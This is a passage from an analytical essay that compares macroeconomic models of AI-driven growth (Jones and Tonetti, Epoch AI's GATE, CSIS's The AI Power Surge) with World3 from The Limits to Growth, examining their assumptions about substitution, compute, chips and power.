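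The list of tasks is also fixed. Jones and Tonetti defend this by noting that if every task is necessary, a new task can also hold up production, so adding it could reduce output. They therefore treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated.

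This defence works if the tasks are broad enough. A narrow list of photography tasks from 1980 would have included developing negatives as an essential task. Digital cameras made that task unnecessary rather than automating it. On a broader list, the task would be "produce a picture", and the digital camera would be a new way to do it. Narrow lists contain more apparent weak links, so the estimated share of automated tasks depends on how finely ChatGPT divided the work.

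Jones and Tonetti base the elasticity on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. These include a survey of many studies, with a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits because firms in the data could also automate tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute than it is when the division of work is fixed. The reasoning is sound, but an upper limit of 0.7 allows a true value of 0.6 as well as 0.3, and the results for cognitive work are very different at those values.

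### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, describes a simulation that Epoch AI built specifically for AI. In the simulation, investment buys chips and pays for research on better chips and algorithms. Larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that carry them out. Digital and human workers, together with ordinary capital, produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

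The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, if automation began at 10^26 effective operations and finished at 10^36, each tenfold increase in compute would automate another 10 percent of tasks. Compute is the main limit while AI can do few tasks. As compute becomes plentiful, the tasks left to people limit output.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, project much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti. They report that world growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. They then add three obstacles: AI companies capture little of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. With these obstacles, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has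 automated 40 percent of tasks.

GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's. Both values come from economy-wide estimates for capital and labour. A rough calculation can separate the effect of the elasticity from that of the speed of automation. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of all labour tasks in unlimited amounts, displaced workers move to the other tasks, and the amount of ordinary capital stays the same. Output rises by about 80 percent at an elasticity of 0.61 and by about 40 percent at 0.3. The table shows those gains spread over three years, a pace closer to GATE's, and over 21 years, the time needed to automate 30 percent of tasks at Jones and Tonetti's historical rate.

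| Elasticity between tasks | Extra growth a year over 3 years | Extra growth a year over 21 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 22% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 1.6% |

At this stage, the speed of automation accounts for most of the disagreement. The elasticity matters more as fewer tasks are left for people. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the same calculation gives a 45-fold rise in output with an elasticity of 0.61 and an eightfold rise with 0.3.

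GATE's early predictions have failed badly. With default settings, it put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, and growth in 2027 at 23 percent. Potlogea and Ho themselves called that growth rate far too aggressive to be plausible, but they took the investment figure as some evidence that the world was spending too little on AI. A simpler explanation for the gap is that nobody could have spent that much, since high-bandwidth memory sold out in 2025 when spending was a tiny fraction of that. GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive, but it doesn't include factories that take three years to build at any price.

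Potlogea and Ho worry that adding obstacles until the results look reasonable would force the model towards a chosen answer. This is a fair concern about obstacles chosen for their effect, but modellers can measure lead times independently. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not its forecasts and are more useful for understanding how the parts interact than for their exact numbers.

*GATE* lists several things its model omits, including a data constraint, separate supplies of electricity and advanced chips, and technical progress unrelated to AI. Without separate supplies, the model can't show whether electricity or chips would run out first. Including the non-AI progress would make growth faster. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thinks that letting the elasticity of substitution change over time could significantly alter the model's predictions. For example, an AI system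 that complements an experienced engineer today may later supervise or replace that engineer, becoming a substitute within the period the model covers.

### Finance, chips and power

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* covers some of the physical inputs that GATE leaves out. It estimates how many chips US spending on generative AI would buy and how much electricity those chips would need. Its three scenarios assume that the boom that began in 2023 lasts two years, as in the dot-com boom; five years, as with personal computers; or at least eight years, as in the Second Industrial Revolution.

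In the longest boom, companies spend $2.35 trillion in total by 2030. CSIS compares each requirement with what might be available:

| Input | Requirement in 2030 | Comparison | CSIS's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | $430 billion a year in interest and depreciation | $7.3 trillion for all US business | manageable |
| Chips | new chips equal to 159 million H100s | 15–50% of TSMC's capacity | demanding but plausible |
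| Power | 84 gigawatts | peak demand in Texas, 85 gigawatts | the most serious obstacle |

The model's links run in only one direction, so a shortage of power doesn't slow spending, raise prices or encourage companies to build their own power stations. The model therefore calculates demand, and CSIS decides afterwards which demand would be hardest to meet. When CSIS assesses chips, it considers TSMC's wafers but not high-bandwidth memory.

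CSIS's price and power figures also seem mismatched. It assumes that the cost of computing equal to one H100 falls by 48 percent a year, based on a trend that includes better algorithms as well as better chips. But the power used by each unit falls by only about 25 percent a year in its figures, reflecting hardware improvements alone. Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, so including them in the price makes a budget appear to buy more hardware, and therefore need more electricity, than it would. If the price fell only as fast as Epoch AI's hardware trend, by half every two and a half years, a dollar spent on chips in 2030 would buy about a tenth as many units as CSIS assumes.

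The power projection nevertheless looks too low so far. Projected additions rise from 3 gigawatts in 2024 to 39 in 2030, which implies about 7 in 2026 at a steady growth rate. Dylan Patel expected about 20 that year. Spending has probably grown much faster than CSIS assumed, more than offsetting the mismatch. If the 2030 total turns out about right, two errors may have cancelled out.

### The Limits to Growth

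The most famous model of this type is World3, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, as people used up the resources, industry had to devote more of its capital to extracting what was left. The share rose from 5 percent while most of the resources remained to 50 percent once only three-tenths were left. Industry could then no longer replace its worn-out machines, and its output fell, followed by food production and population.

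In the standard run, growth ended in collapse before the middle of the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead. No one had specified in advance that this new constraint would take over, and finding such shifts is the purpose of these models. Delays made the outcome worse, because pollution took years to do its full harm and industry kept expanding after it had passed a safe level.

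The assumptions about substitution mattered more than the number of variables. World3 combined all minerals and fuels into one resource, equal to about 250 years of supply at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a rate g, a supply of S years lasts

ln(1 + g × S) ÷ g years.

A resource stock that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts 60 years if use grows by 4 percent a year, and doubling the stock adds only 16 years. If output grows by 4 percent a year but the resources needed per unit of output fall by 2 percent a year, the original stock lasts 90 years. If they fall as fast as output grows, it lasts the full 250. A steady 2 percent annual improvement in efficiency therefore helps more than doubling the stock.

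Meadows and colleagues tested better technology mostly as one-time changes. In one run, pollution per unit of output fell to a quarter of its previous level, an improvement that industrial growth of 3.5 percent a year cancels in 40 years. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex let technology keep improving in the parts of World3 where Meadows and colleagues had not, and the collapse was postponed indefinitely. This shows that the collapse followed from an assumption about technology that World3 could not test, though it doesn't prove that technology will always improve fast enough.

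Later comparisons with data have supported the book more than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run better than the two alternatives he tested. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with newer data. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, in which the decline is much milder. The scenarios had barely separated by then, so she could not tell from the data which was right. Jones and Tonetti's simulated paths have the same problem.

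A good fit before the turning point is also weak evidence that the turning point will come. Population and industrial output mostly kept growing for those fifty years, so extending their trends without any model of resources would also have predicted them fairly well. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to match recent data and still got a collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later. But they kept the original equations, including the single resource and the rising share of capital needed to extract it. A more direct test would be to check whether mining and energy take up a rapidly growing share of the world's industrial investment, as they must in World3 before output falls.
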